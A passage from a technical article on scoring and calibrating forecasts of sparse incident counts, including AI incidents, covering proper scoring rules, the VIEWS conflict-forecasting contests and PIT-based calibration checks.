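| RMSSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Poisson deviance | infinite | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Mean-based MAE | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Mean-based MSE | 0.34 | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Every ordinary error puts the near-perfect forecaster first, and the mean-based ones put them last, as mean-based MAPE did.

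The evidence for the mean-based errors also depends on the ranking that Prestwich and colleagues assumed in advance, with Croston's method first, smoothing second and zero last. They concede that other researchers may reasonably disagree, and one of their own simulations gives a reason to. In it, each period has either one sale or none, and the state flips with probability 0.3 from one period to the next. Smoothing has a lower MSE (0.245) than Croston's method (0.264), which they count as a failure of MSE. But the chance of a sale is 70% after a period with a sale and 30% after an empty one, so a method that follows the recent past ought to do better here.

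A forecaster who knew those two probabilities and forecast 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly would have an MSE of 0.21, the lowest possible. But their mean-based squared error, measured against the overall average of 0.5 as in the simulation, would be 0.04, worse than smoothing (0.028) and Croston's method (0.013). The measure is reliable only when the scorer knows the right mean for each period, and for real incidents that mean is what the forecasts are trying to estimate.

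### A contest that "no change" won

Conflict researchers found out in public what a median-seeking score can do. VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month. Its first prediction contest, which *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes, drew 15 teams. They had to forecast, for African countries or for map squares about 55 kilometres wide, the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths:

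Y = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths s months earlier + 1)

with s running from two to seven months. The forecasts covered October 2020 to March 2021, then still in the future, and a test period from 2017 to 2019. The organisers announced MSE as the main measure, and many teams tuned their models to it.

The targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation (TADDA) was designed to also reward forecasts for getting the direction right, since a war that escalates calls for a different response from one that subsides. It adds a penalty to the absolute error when the forecast and outcome lie on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048, about a 5% change either way. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. A forecast of 0.5 followed by an outcome of −0.3 therefore scores 0.8 for the error plus 0.452 for the wrong direction.

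At country level, a forecast of "no change" everywhere had a better average TADDA score than every model in the contest. The independent scoring committee decided that TADDA was not a sensible way to pick a winner and relied on MSE instead.

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains why TADDA favours forecasts near zero. TADDA is based on an absolute error, so a forecaster who is unsure of the direction does best with the median, and 72% of the observed changes were exactly zero. The direction penalty then pulls forecasts further toward zero. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to a rise beyond the band and a 25% chance to a fall beyond it does best to forecast 0.048, the edge of the band, however large the rise might be. This forecaster should go past the edge only if the chance of a rise is above 62.5%, and even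 then the best forecast is lower than the median. TADDA therefore discourages forecasters from committing to a direction, although it was meant to reward them for predicting it correctly.

To test the explanation, Bracher and colleagues built a very simple model that treats the last nine monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes. From the same predictive distribution they took two point forecasts, the mean and the number that minimises expected TADDA, and scored both on the 2017–2019 country data:

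| Forecast | MSE | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| Weighted combination of the contest entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, tailored to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The tailored forecast and the mean came from the same set of beliefs, but the tailored forecast beat "no change" on TADDA and did much worse than the mean on MSE. Its margin over "no change" was only 3%, but it held for every window from two to eight months. With windows of three to seven months, even the means did slightly better than "no change", so it was possible to win on TADDA. The score mainly penalised teams for answering the question they had prepared for.

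Bracher and colleagues conclude that organisers who use several measures should choose ones that all match the same feature of the distribution. To assess predictions of direction, they suggest scoring the probability of an increase separately. A more general solution is to collect whole distributions, as the second VIEWS contest did, which removes the need to choose between the mean and the median.

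A forecast of the whole distribution also shows how likely a month with many events is, which no point forecast can. Kolassa compares a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, both with a mean of 0.4. For both, the best forecast is 0 under MAE and 0.4 under MSE, but the probability of more than three events in a month is 2.6% under the negative binomial and 0.08% under the Poisson. In *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012) compared models on the monthly demand for 1,046 car parts. They reported MASE but put more emphasis on measures of the whole distribution, because someone stocking a warehouse has to know how likely a month of high demand is.

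## Which scores work for whole probability distributions?

A forecaster who submits a probability for every possible count provides more information than one who submits a single number, but also has more ways to misreport their beliefs. The scoring rule should therefore give them no reason to do so. Statisticians call such a rule proper.

Write S(P, y) for the penalty that a forecast P receives when the count turns out to be y. If the forecaster believes that the count follows a distribution Q, their expected penalty for submitting P is

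S(P, Q) = Σ Q(y) · S(P, y)

summed over all counts. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the condition clearly in 1956.

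### How an improper score pays for misreporting

Suppose forecasters give a probability p that next month will have at least one incident. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An obvious penalty is the distance |p − y|, but Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, a chapter on predicting epidemics, warn against it because it is improper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of

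0.3 · (1 − p) + 0.7 · p = 0.3 + 0.4p

An honest answer gets an average penalty of 0.42, while an answer of zero gets 0.30. For any belief below 50%, the best answer is zero. Absolute errors cause the same problem because they reward forecasting the median, and the median of a yes-or-no outcome is always 0 or 1. On the example series, the all-zero forecast gets a penalty of 0.42 and the Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 gets 0.49.

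Squaring the distance removes the incentive. The expected penalty becomes 0.21 + (p − 0.3)², which is smallest at p = 0.3.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, the plan for the second contest on conflict deaths, think it unlikely that their contestants deliberately exploit an improper score. But modellers who tune their models to the announced score can end up with shaded forecasts even without intending to. Even if every entry is honest, an improper score can rank a worse forecast above a better one, as it did with the all-zero forecast above.

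Propriety doesn't guarantee much on its own. A rule that gives every forecast a penalty of 7 is proper, as inlabru's *Proper posterior prediction scores*, a documentation page for a statistics package, points out in more general terms, and it is useless. Strictly proper rules can disagree too. Any proper rule splits the expected penalty into two parts,

S(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) + d(P, Q)

where S(Q, Q) is what a forecaster who knows the truth still has to pay, and d(P, Q) is the extra cost of being wrong. Every strictly proper rule makes d zero for the true distribution and positive for all others, but each measures wrongness in its own way. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two imperfect forecasters can therefore swap places when the rule changes, even with unlimited data.

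A proper score can also stop being proper if the organiser processes it further. Many fields report a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's penalty divided by the penalty of a baseline. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The effect can be drastic for rare events. Suppose the baseline always forecasts a 5% chance of an incident, and the organiser divides the forecaster's squared error by the baseline's each month. The baseline's penalty is 0.0025 in an empty month and 0.9025 in a month with an incident, so an error in an empty month counts 361 times as much as the same error in a month with an incident. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.1%. If the organiser adds up the penalties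 before dividing, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem.

### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the count that occurred:

LS(P, y) = −ln P(y)

For a Poisson forecast with mean 0.6, the log score is 0.60 for an empty month, 1.11 for a month with one incident and 2.31 for a month with two. The average over the example series is 1.01. If the true rate were 0.6, this forecast's expected score would be 1.02, so an average near 1 is about as good as a constant forecast can get here. (Hegre and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes every score 1.44 times as large.) The all-zero forecast scores a perfect 0 in each of the seven empty months but infinity in each of the other five, so its average is infinite.

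When every forecast is a Poisson distribution, log score and Poisson deviance rank the forecasts in the same order, because the two differ only by a factor of two and a term that depends on the outcomes alone.

The log score depends only on the probability given to the count that occurred, a property called locality. With three or more possible outcomes, it is the only proper local score, apart from rescaling. To see why, suppose the penalty is a smooth function s of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, q₂, … chooses p₁, p₂, … to minimise the expected penalty Σ qₖ · s(pₖ). At the minimum, moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another leaves the expected penalty unchanged to first order, so qₖ · s′(pₖ) is the same for every k. Under a proper score, honesty is optimal, so pₖ = qₖ and q · s′(q) must be constant, which is true only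 if s is logarithmic. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result holds even if s is not assumed to be smooth.

### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score, or RPS, works with cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the forecast probability of k or fewer incidents. Then

RPS(P, y) = Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})²

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the count was k or less and 0 otherwise.

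The Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 gets a ranked probability score of 0.32 in a month with one incident. At k = 0, the forecast's cumulative probability is 54.9% and the observed cumulative value is 0, which contributes 0.549² = 0.301. At k = 1, the forecast has reached 87.8% and the observed value is 1, which contributes 0.122² = 0.015. The later terms add less than 0.001. The same forecast scores 0.22 in a month with no incidents and 1.07 in a month with two, and it averages 0.39 over the example series.

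The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral over all numbers. For counts, both the forecast and the observed curve are flat between whole numbers, so the integral adds up strips of width one and equals the RPS. The score can also be written as

E|Y − y| − ½ · E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number f, the second term disappears and the first is |f − y|. So the score of a one-number forecast is its absolute error, which is why contests can rank point forecasts and distributions in one table.

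The all-zero forecast gives a single number, so its RPS equals its MAE, which is 0.58 on the example series. The Poisson forecast scores better, at 0.39, although the gap narrows as incidents become rarer. A single-number forecast of 0.6 has the same mean as the Poisson forecast but scores 0.68, so the Poisson forecast's entire advantage over it comes from stating how the probability is spread.

### The Brier score for "any incident or none"

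Brier's own rule is the squared distance from the misreporting example. For the question whether a month has any incident at all, with forecast probability p,

BS = (p − y)²

The Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 gives p = 0.451 and scores 0.244 on the example series. The all-zero forecast scores 5/12, or 0.417. Answering 50% every month scores 0.25, so the Poisson forecast is only slightly better than that on this question. That is a fair result for a forecaster who doesn't know which months will have incidents.

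The inlabru page notes that the Brier score is strictly proper for the event but not for the underlying counts. A forecaster who gives a 45.1% chance of at least one incident and predicts ten incidents if any occur gets the same score of 0.244.

Adding up the Brier scores for every threshold removes the limitation and gives the RPS. The Poisson forecast's Brier score is 0.244 for "one or more" incidents, 0.141 for "two or more" and 0.001 for "three or more", which sum to its RPS of 0.386. In sparse data, most of the RPS therefore comes from the Brier score for whether any incident occurs.

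### Scores that need only a summary

Some forecasts come with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ but no probabilities. The time-series forecast of 0.8 self-driving incidents a month is one, since its 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.87. The Dawid–Sebastiani score can grade it:

DSS = ((y − μ)/σ)² + 2 ln σ

The first term penalises outcomes far from the mean, relative to the claimed spread, and the second penalises claiming a large spread. (Held and Meyer print a minus sign before the squared term, which would reward missing by a wide margin. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, has the plus.)

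The Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 has a Dawid–Sebastiani score of 0.45 on the example series. The formula breaks down for the all-zero forecast because σ is zero, which makes one term an infinite reward and the other a division by zero. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because distributions with the same mean and variance always score the same. For example, a forecast of 58% for no incidents, 24% for one and 18% for two has a mean and variance of 0.6. It gets the same score as the Poisson in every month, although it rules out a month with three incidents.

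The interval score grades a range from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Gneiting and Raftery proposed it as a rule that rewards narrow ranges and charges for misses:

IS = (U − L) + (2/α) · (L − y) if y < L, or + (2/α) · (y − U) if y > U

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each incident by which the count falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The Poisson forecast with mean 0.6 has the interval 0 to 2 and scores 2 in every month of the example series. The all-zero forecast has the interval 0 to 0 and scores 20 times the count, for an average of 11.7.

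That win is less decisive than it looks, because the interval score is very blunt at these counts. Every Poisson forecast with a mean between 0.36 and 0.81 has the same 90% interval, 0 to 2, and so gets the same score. At a mean of 0.05 the interval is 0 to 0, so a careful forecast of a rare event scores the same as one that always predicts zero. For the all-zero forecast, the interval score adds nothing to the RPS, since it is just 20 times as large. In Hegre and colleagues' results, the benchmark of no deaths anywhere shows the same ratio, averaging 56.84 on CRPS and 1136.80 on the interval score.

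The table adds two forecasts. One is the negative binomial with mean 0.6 and r = 2, which fitted the self-driving series about as well as the Poisson. The other is from the near-perfect forecaster, who now gives probabilities of 90% on zero and 10% on one in months with no incidents, and 100% on the correct count in the other months.

| Mean score on the example series | Always 0 | Poisson | Negative binomial | Near-perfect |
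|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | infinite | 1.014 | 1.024 | 0.061 |
| RPS | 0.583 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.006 |
| Brier, any incident | 0.417 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.006 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | undefined | 0.450 | 0.491 | undefined |
| Interval score, 90% | 11.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.58 |

Every score that is defined for the near-perfect forecaster ranks that forecaster first, and none ranks the all-zero forecast above the Poisson. The ranking of the Poisson and the negative binomial varies by score, but the differences are far too small to be meaningful after twelve months.

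### Does a forecast of zero deserve an infinite penalty?

An infinite log score is justified for the same reason as an infinite Poisson deviance, because the forecaster ruled out an incident and one happened. The forecaster can avoid this penalty by moving 1% of the probability from zero to the positive counts, which worsens the score by only 0.01 in each empty month. Capping the penalty creates a problem under the locality result. A capped score that still depends only on the probability of what happened is no longer a logarithm, so it cannot be proper with three or more outcomes.

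The objection to the log score is that one month can decide a comparison between forecasters. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what happened in just one of a hundred categories ties with one who does so in all of them, because both receive an infinite penalty. Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If the forecast gave one chance in a million to what happened, the penalty is 13.8, as much as fourteen ordinary months of the Poisson forecast. The incident behind that penalty might even be a coding error in the database. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the log score's penalties as harsh regardless of how close the forecast was overall, and Hegre and colleagues say that on their data it would produce infinite penalties "regularly".

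Many zero probabilities in submitted forecasts come from the submission format rather than the forecaster's beliefs. The VIEWS contest accepts a forecast as a set of between 15 and 1,000 random draws from the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster with a Poisson distribution of mean 0.6 submits 15 draws, there is a 21% chance that none of them is a two. A month with two incidents would then get an infinite penalty under the log score, though the forecaster gave it a 10% chance. Even with 1,000 draws, there is about a 70% chance that none of them is a five. An infinite penalty is reasonable when a forecaster enters "0%", but not when the zero comes from a simulation that was too short. Held and Meyer also warn about this problem, and suggest averaging probabilities calculated from the model's formulas instead of counting draws.

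### Floors, mixtures and bins

The simplest remedy is a **floor**, a minimum probability that replaces any lower one. As with the deviance, the all-zero forecast's score depends on the floor (on the example series, it is 1.92 with a floor of 1% and 5.76 with a floor of one in a million). Its rank is the same with either floor, since only a floor above 8.8% would put it ahead of the Poisson forecast.

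For rarer events, the floor does change the incentives. Suppose the chance of an incident is 2% a month and the floor is 1%. A forecaster who honestly reports 2% has an expected penalty of 0.098. A forecaster who reports 0% gets no penalty in months without an incident and −ln 0.01 = 4.6 in months with one, which averages 0.092, so the dishonest forecast scores better. As a rule of thumb, reporting zero for a rare event gives a better expected score than honesty whenever the floor is more than about a third of the true probability, so a floor does the most harm in the categories with the fewest incidents.

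**Mixing with a baseline** has a similar flaw. The scorer replaces each forecast with, say, 95% of the forecast plus 5% of a baseline. If the baseline is the Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, the all-zero forecast scores 1.93. But forecasters who know the baseline and its weight can undo the mixing in advance. If the baseline chance of an incident is 45%, someone who believes the chance is 10% should submit 8.2%, and someone who believes it is below about 2.3% should submit zero.

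The VIEWS organisers combine binning with a floor. They expand or shrink every forecast to 1,000 draws and sort the draws into 11 bins: 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and so on up to 1,001 or more deaths. They then add one draw to each bin so that none is empty. The correct bin holds between 1 and 1,001 of the 1,011 draws, so the penalty is at most log₂ 1011, or about 9.98. The organisers acknowledge that, because of the binning, the score is no longer proper.

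Binning seems harmless, because a log score on bins is still proper, though it ignores differences within a bin. The extra draws make the score improper. With them, a forecaster who believes a bin has a 1% chance does best to put 0.91% of the draws there, and one who believes the chance is below 0.1% should put none there. This distortion is small, and the arbitrary size of the maximum penalty matters more. The maximum is 9.98 with 1,000 draws and would be 13.3 with 10,000. The benchmark that forecasts no deaths anywhere averages 1.59 on this score at country level, which works out to the maximum penalty in about 16% of country-months. Nearly its whole score therefore depends on a number that the organisers chose for convenience.

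In a worked example from the same plan, the forecast consists of the six draws 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4, and the outcome is 10. No draw falls in the bin from 6 to 10, so the penalty should be the maximum. Instead, the penalty in the plan is 2.46, as if the forecaster had given that bin an 18% chance. A signal-processing routine stretches the six draws to 1,000 by interpolating between neighbouring values, so it apparently adds draws between 2 and 11 that nobody submitted. Teams that submit all 1,000 draws are not affected.

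A cleaner remedy is to restrict the entries without changing the score. The organiser can ask for a table of probabilities and refuse any entry that gives less than 0.1% to any count from 0 to 5 or to "6 or more". The score then applies to the submitted probabilities, so nobody gains by misreporting their beliefs, though forecasters must round up any probability below 0.1%. Rounding up adds at most 0.006 to their penalty in an empty month, and the penalty in any month is at most 6.9.

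### Log score or RPS?

The log score and the RPS differ most visibly in how they treat probability placed close to the actual count. Suppose a month has two incidents. One forecaster put 10% on two and 90% on one, and another put 10% on two and 90% on zero. Both get a log score of 2.30 because each gave the outcome 10%. Their RPS values are 0.81 and 1.62, where lower is better. Giving some credit for coming close makes sense if two incidents cost roughly twice as much as one, for instance to an insurer.

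Because the RPS rewards probability placed near the outcome, it can favor a forecast that gave the outcome itself a lower probability. Suppose that one incident occurs. A forecaster who put 60% on zero and 40% on one gets an RPS of 0.36. A forecaster who put 35% on zero, 30% on one and 35% on two gets a better score, 0.245. Hegre and colleagues give this as a reason to use the log score alongside CRPS, their main measure.

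The two scores differ much more in bad months. The negative binomial forecast gives a month with four incidents a probability of 0.84%, nearly three times the Poisson's 0.30%. The log scores are 4.78 for the negative binomial and 5.82 for the Poisson, a gap about as large as the average score for a whole month. The RPS values are almost equal, at 3.00 and 3.02, because squaring a small cumulative gap makes it tiny. An unweighted RPS is therefore of very little use for comparing forecasts of bad months. The log score is better but also has limits. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under any proper scoring rule, every distribution has another with a different kind of tail and an almost identical expected score. This is one motive for scores that give extra weight to chosen outcomes.

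Like MAE, the RPS is measured in incidents, so the busiest category can dominate an average across categories. At 13 incidents a month, the recent rate for deepfakes, even a forecaster who knows the true Poisson distribution expects an RPS of about 2, compared with 0.38 for self-driving cars.

Real contests show how much the choice can matter. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, compared five models of weekly earthquake counts in 8,993 cells of a map of Italy, nearly all of them zero. They scored only the expected counts. Under squared error a single model came first, and under the Poisson score, which ranks forecasts as the Poisson deviance does, a weighted combination of three models did. Held and Meyer forecast flu cases in Switzerland 30 weeks ahead with four statistical methods. The method with the best Dawid–Sebastiani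 score had the worst log score of the four. (Simple historical averages beat all four on both.)

Held and Meyer conclude that evaluators should calculate several scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) reports the same advice from weather forecasting, because no single rule captures everything. *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data* (Czado, Gneiting and Held, 2009) combines proper scores with two checks of calibration, meaning the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Kolassa, working on daily retail sales, advises forecasting and assessing whole distributions, with a calibration test as the main tool and proper scores as the alternative.

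Different scores can pick different winners, though, so an organiser who wants a ranking still has to name the main score in advance. For sparse incident counts, the log score is the better choice if the aim is to judge how well forecasters predict the chance of a month with many incidents, provided that they submit probabilities and not draws. The RPS is easier to run because it accepts draws, tables and single numbers, and no entry can make it infinite.

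## How can calibration be checked on very small counts?

A proper score can show that one forecaster did better than another, but not what was wrong with the worse forecasts. To find that out, evaluators check calibration. If a forecaster repeatedly gives a 55% chance of no incidents in a month, about 55% of those months should have none. Two common checks are counting how often outcomes fall inside the forecast's intervals and plotting a histogram of "probability integral transforms". Both work well for continuous quantities such as wind speed but mislead when incident counts are as low as those for self-driving cars.

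### Intervals that cover too much

A central 90% interval is meant to leave out 5% of the probability at each end. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 puts 54.9% on zero, so the interval starts at zero and no outcome can fall below it. Its upper end is 2, the lowest count with at least 95% of the probability at or below it. The interval from 0 to 2 covers 97.7% of outcomes, and shortening it to 0 to 1 lowers the coverage to 87.8%, so no interval that starts at zero can cover exactly 90%. The central 50% interval runs from 0 to 1 and also covers 87.8%, which is even further from its intended coverage.

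The same thing happens for every Poisson distribution with a mean below about 3, because zero then has a probability above 5%. The interval starts at zero, with no probability below it instead of the intended 5%, so the "90%" interval covers at least 95%.

Coverage above 90% does not show that a forecast was cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 every month, and 92% of the outcomes fall between 0 and 2. This exceeds a 90% target, but the forecast implied that only 2.3% of months would fall outside that interval, and more than three times as many did (8%). The fair comparison is between the observed coverage and the probability that the forecast gave to the interval.

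*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that exact coverage may be impossible when the outcome is discrete. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) describes a conservative method for discrete distributions that guarantees coverage at or above the nominal level. This suits someone who needs a safe upper limit, but it doesn't help judge whether the forecast's probabilities were right. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) calls classical prediction intervals "not meaningful" for discrete-valued series. In its approach, the user picks a set of counts, such as "zero" or "two or more", and the forecaster estimates the probability of that set, with a confidence interval around the estimate.

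Overall coverage also doesn't show where the misses are. If 57% of months have no incidents and every interval includes zero, all the misses occur in the other 43%. The intervals could then miss 23% of the months with incidents and still cover 90% of all months. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) found this pattern in forecasts of conflict deaths. A standard conformal method, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on past data, came close to 90% coverage overall but covered far too many of the zeros and too few of the other outcomes. Calibrating separately for different ranges of deaths corrected both problems but made the intervals wider.

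Uneven coverage doesn't prove that a forecast is bad. If the true rate is 0.05 incidents a month, a forecaster who knows it will give a 90% interval of 0 to 0, which covers every empty month and no month with an incident.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the share of the forecast's probability that lies at or below the actual outcome:

u = F(y)

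where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution. If a forecast of wind speed is right, the outcome should land in the lowest tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time, in the next tenth another tenth of the time, and so on. A histogram of u over many forecasts should then be flat. A U shape means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. Values pile up near 1 if the forecasts are too low and near 0 if they are too high.

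With counts, even a perfect forecast fails this test. For a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, u is 0.549 in an empty month, 0.878 in a month with one incident and 0.977 in a month with two. A ten-bar histogram of u would have nothing in the first five bars, 55% of the months in the sixth, 33% in the ninth and 12% in the tenth. Anyone reading it in the usual way would conclude that the forecasts were much too low.

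The **randomised PIT** repairs this by drawing a random point within the jump that the cumulative distribution makes at y:

u = F(y − 1) + v · (F(y) − F(y − 1))

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, and F(−1) is 0. For a month with one incident, the jump runs from 0.549 to 0.878. If v is 0.25, u is 0.631, and if v is 0.9, u is 0.845. Empty months spread evenly between 0 and 0.549, and if the forecast is right they make up 54.9% of all months, so that part of the histogram is flat. The same holds for every other count. (The formula in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to a forecasting package, starts from F(y) instead of F(y − 1). Used as printed, it would give some empty months a value above 1.)

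The drawback is that the result depends on the random numbers. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) tested a closely related method on 100 simulated Poisson outcomes with a small mean, and two sets of random numbers for the same data led to quite different conclusions. A forecaster with twelve months of incident counts could redraw the random numbers until the histogram made the forecasts look calibrated.

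Czado and colleagues proposed a **non-randomised PIT** that spreads each month evenly over its jump instead of picking one point. For a month with one incident under the Poisson forecast, the steps are:

1. Find the ends of the jump, F(0) = 0.549 and F(1) = 0.878. Its width is 0.329.
2. For each bar of the histogram, find how much of the jump lies inside it. The bar from 0.5 to 0.6 contains the stretch from 0.549 to 0.6, which is 0.051 wide.
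3. Divide by the width of the jump. That bar gets 0.051/0.329, or 16% of the month.
4. Do the same for every month and add up the bars.

| Bar of the histogram | One month with one incident | All twelve months of the example series | Perfectly flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five bars from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
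| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.2 |

*New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that the method gives the average of infinitely many randomised versions, which removes all the randomisation noise. It also shows that tests based on the method are better at detecting a wrong model.

The histogram for the example series has a slight U shape, which comes from differences of a month or less between how often each count was expected and how often it occurred. A U shape would normally suggest that the forecast is too narrow, but when the forecast is the same every month, the ten bars contain no more information than a comparison of those expected and observed frequencies.

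The all-zero forecast does fail visibly. Its cumulative distribution is already 1 at zero, so the jump at any higher count has no width. Paul and Meyer's code in the R package surveillance puts a month with any incidents at 1 and issues a warning. On the example series, the top bar would contain 5.7 months and each of the others 0.7. On a series without any incidents, though, the histogram is perfectly flat.

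A newer method, double PIT calibration, leaves u = F(y) as it is and compares its lumpy distribution with the lumpy one that the forecasts imply. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) prove in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that this check is logically independent of the older ones. They construct one forecast that passes it and fails all the others they consider, and another that does nearly the reverse.

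All of these checks need a lot of data. Kolassa applied the randomised version to daily sales from two retailers, covering 1,000 products or product groups at each, with forecasts up to 100 days ahead. The Poisson model clearly failed, and the negative binomial did about as well as using past sales on the same weekday. The forecasts gave too low a probability to days with high sales. A monthly series of one kind of AI incident would take thousands of years to provide as many observations.

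### Comparing the forecast chance of an empty month with what happened

For sparse counts, the simplest useful check is to put months with similar forecasts into groups and compare the average forecast chance of an empty month with the share that were empty. The same can be done for "two or more". Resin and colleagues call the formal version threshold calibration:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every t

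If a forecast is calibrated, then among all the months in which it gave an 80% chance of t incidents or fewer, 80% should have had t or fewer. Setting t to 0 checks the forecast chance of an empty month, and setting t to 1 checks the chance of two or more incidents. Calibration for counts has many competing definitions, but Resin and colleagues show that most of them coincide for yes-or-no outcomes, so the choice among them matters little for the check on empty months.

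On the example series, the Poisson forecast is close for months with no incidents (55% forecast, 58% observed) and less close for months with two or more (12% forecast, 17% observed).

The self-driving series shows why the groups matter. Abraham and colleagues count 46 months with no incidents among the 85 most recent, which leaves 27 among the first 43 of the series' 128 months. (They date the recent period from January 2019, which would make it 74 months long, but their percentages fit 85.) The table compares the actual share of months with no incidents in each period with the shares expected under a constant Poisson rate of 0.6 and under their regression, in which the rate rises over time.

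| Months | Share actually empty | Chance under a constant rate | Chance under a rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 43 | 63% | 55% | 70% |
| Last 85 | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| All 128 | 57% | 55% | 60% |

Over the whole period, both models look well calibrated. For the first 43 months, the constant-rate model implies about 24 months with no incidents and the rising-rate model about 30. The actual number was 27. Chance alone could move either model's number by about three, so this check cannot tell which model is better. Both models were also fitted to these months, so the test is easier than it would be for a real forecast.

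Grouping forecasts can also hide errors that cancel out. One of Resin and colleagues' examples can be read as a forecast of 0, 1 or 2 incidents. The forecaster gives a 25% chance of two incidents in two kinds of month. The true chance is 10% in the more common kind and 70% in the other, and the average over all these months is 25%. A table grouped by the forecast chance would put both kinds in one row and show perfect calibration. Grouping by something else the evaluator knows, such as incident type or year, can reveal the error.

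Forecasts submitted as random draws have the opposite problem, because they look wrong even if the forecaster is right. Suppose a forecaster knows the distribution is Poisson with mean 0.6 and submits 15 draws from it each month. The true chance of an empty month is 55%. In some months 10 of the draws will be zeros, which implies a 67% chance, and in others only 6 will be, which implies 40%. Resin and colleagues prove that such forecasts are right on average but not group by group. An evaluator would see a forecaster who exaggerates in both directions, although the only fault is having too few draws.

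### How much can a few periods show?

Three periods give very little evidence about an interval's coverage, and they give none if the forecaster adjusted the width until all three outcomes were inside, as one team forecasting AI incidents did. An interval that covers only half of all outcomes will still cover three out of three 12.5% of the time (0.5³ = 0.125), and one that covers 90% will miss at least one of the three 27% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an interval covers more than 90% of outcomes would take 29 periods without a miss.

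Counting empty months is only slightly more informative. If a Poisson forecast predicts a mean of 0.6 incidents per month, 4 to 10 empty months in a year is unsurprising. An evaluator who flags the forecast when three or fewer months are empty will wrongly flag an accurate one in 3.6% of years. If the true rate is 1.2, twice the forecast, the same rule will flag the forecast in only 49% of years.

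Combining many types of incident adds evidence only if their counts don't all rise and fall together. Months of heavy press coverage could raise the counts in several categories at once, and twenty categories would then provide much less evidence than twenty independent series.

### Calibrated and useless

Even with unlimited data, calibration alone would not show which forecaster is best. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre moved from one period to the next. One forecaster knew the centre each time. Another always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, as someone relying on past frequencies would. A third assigned each forecast at random to one of three biased students. All three had essentially flat PIT histograms, so the check could not distinguish the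 best possible forecaster from one who ignored current conditions.

Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast's probability is, and it depends only on the forecast. Sharpness alone doesn't show that a forecast is good, because a forecast that puts all its probability on zero is as sharp as possible.

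A proper score combines the two. For the question whether a month has any incident, the average Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Group the months by forecast probability p, and let o(p) be the share of months with an incident in each group and o the share overall. Then

average Brier score = average of (p − o(p))² − average of (o(p) − o)² + o · (1 − o)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is a reward for separating months with a high chance of an incident from months with a low one, and it is zero for anyone who gives the same forecast every month. The last depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster. On the example series, the parts are:

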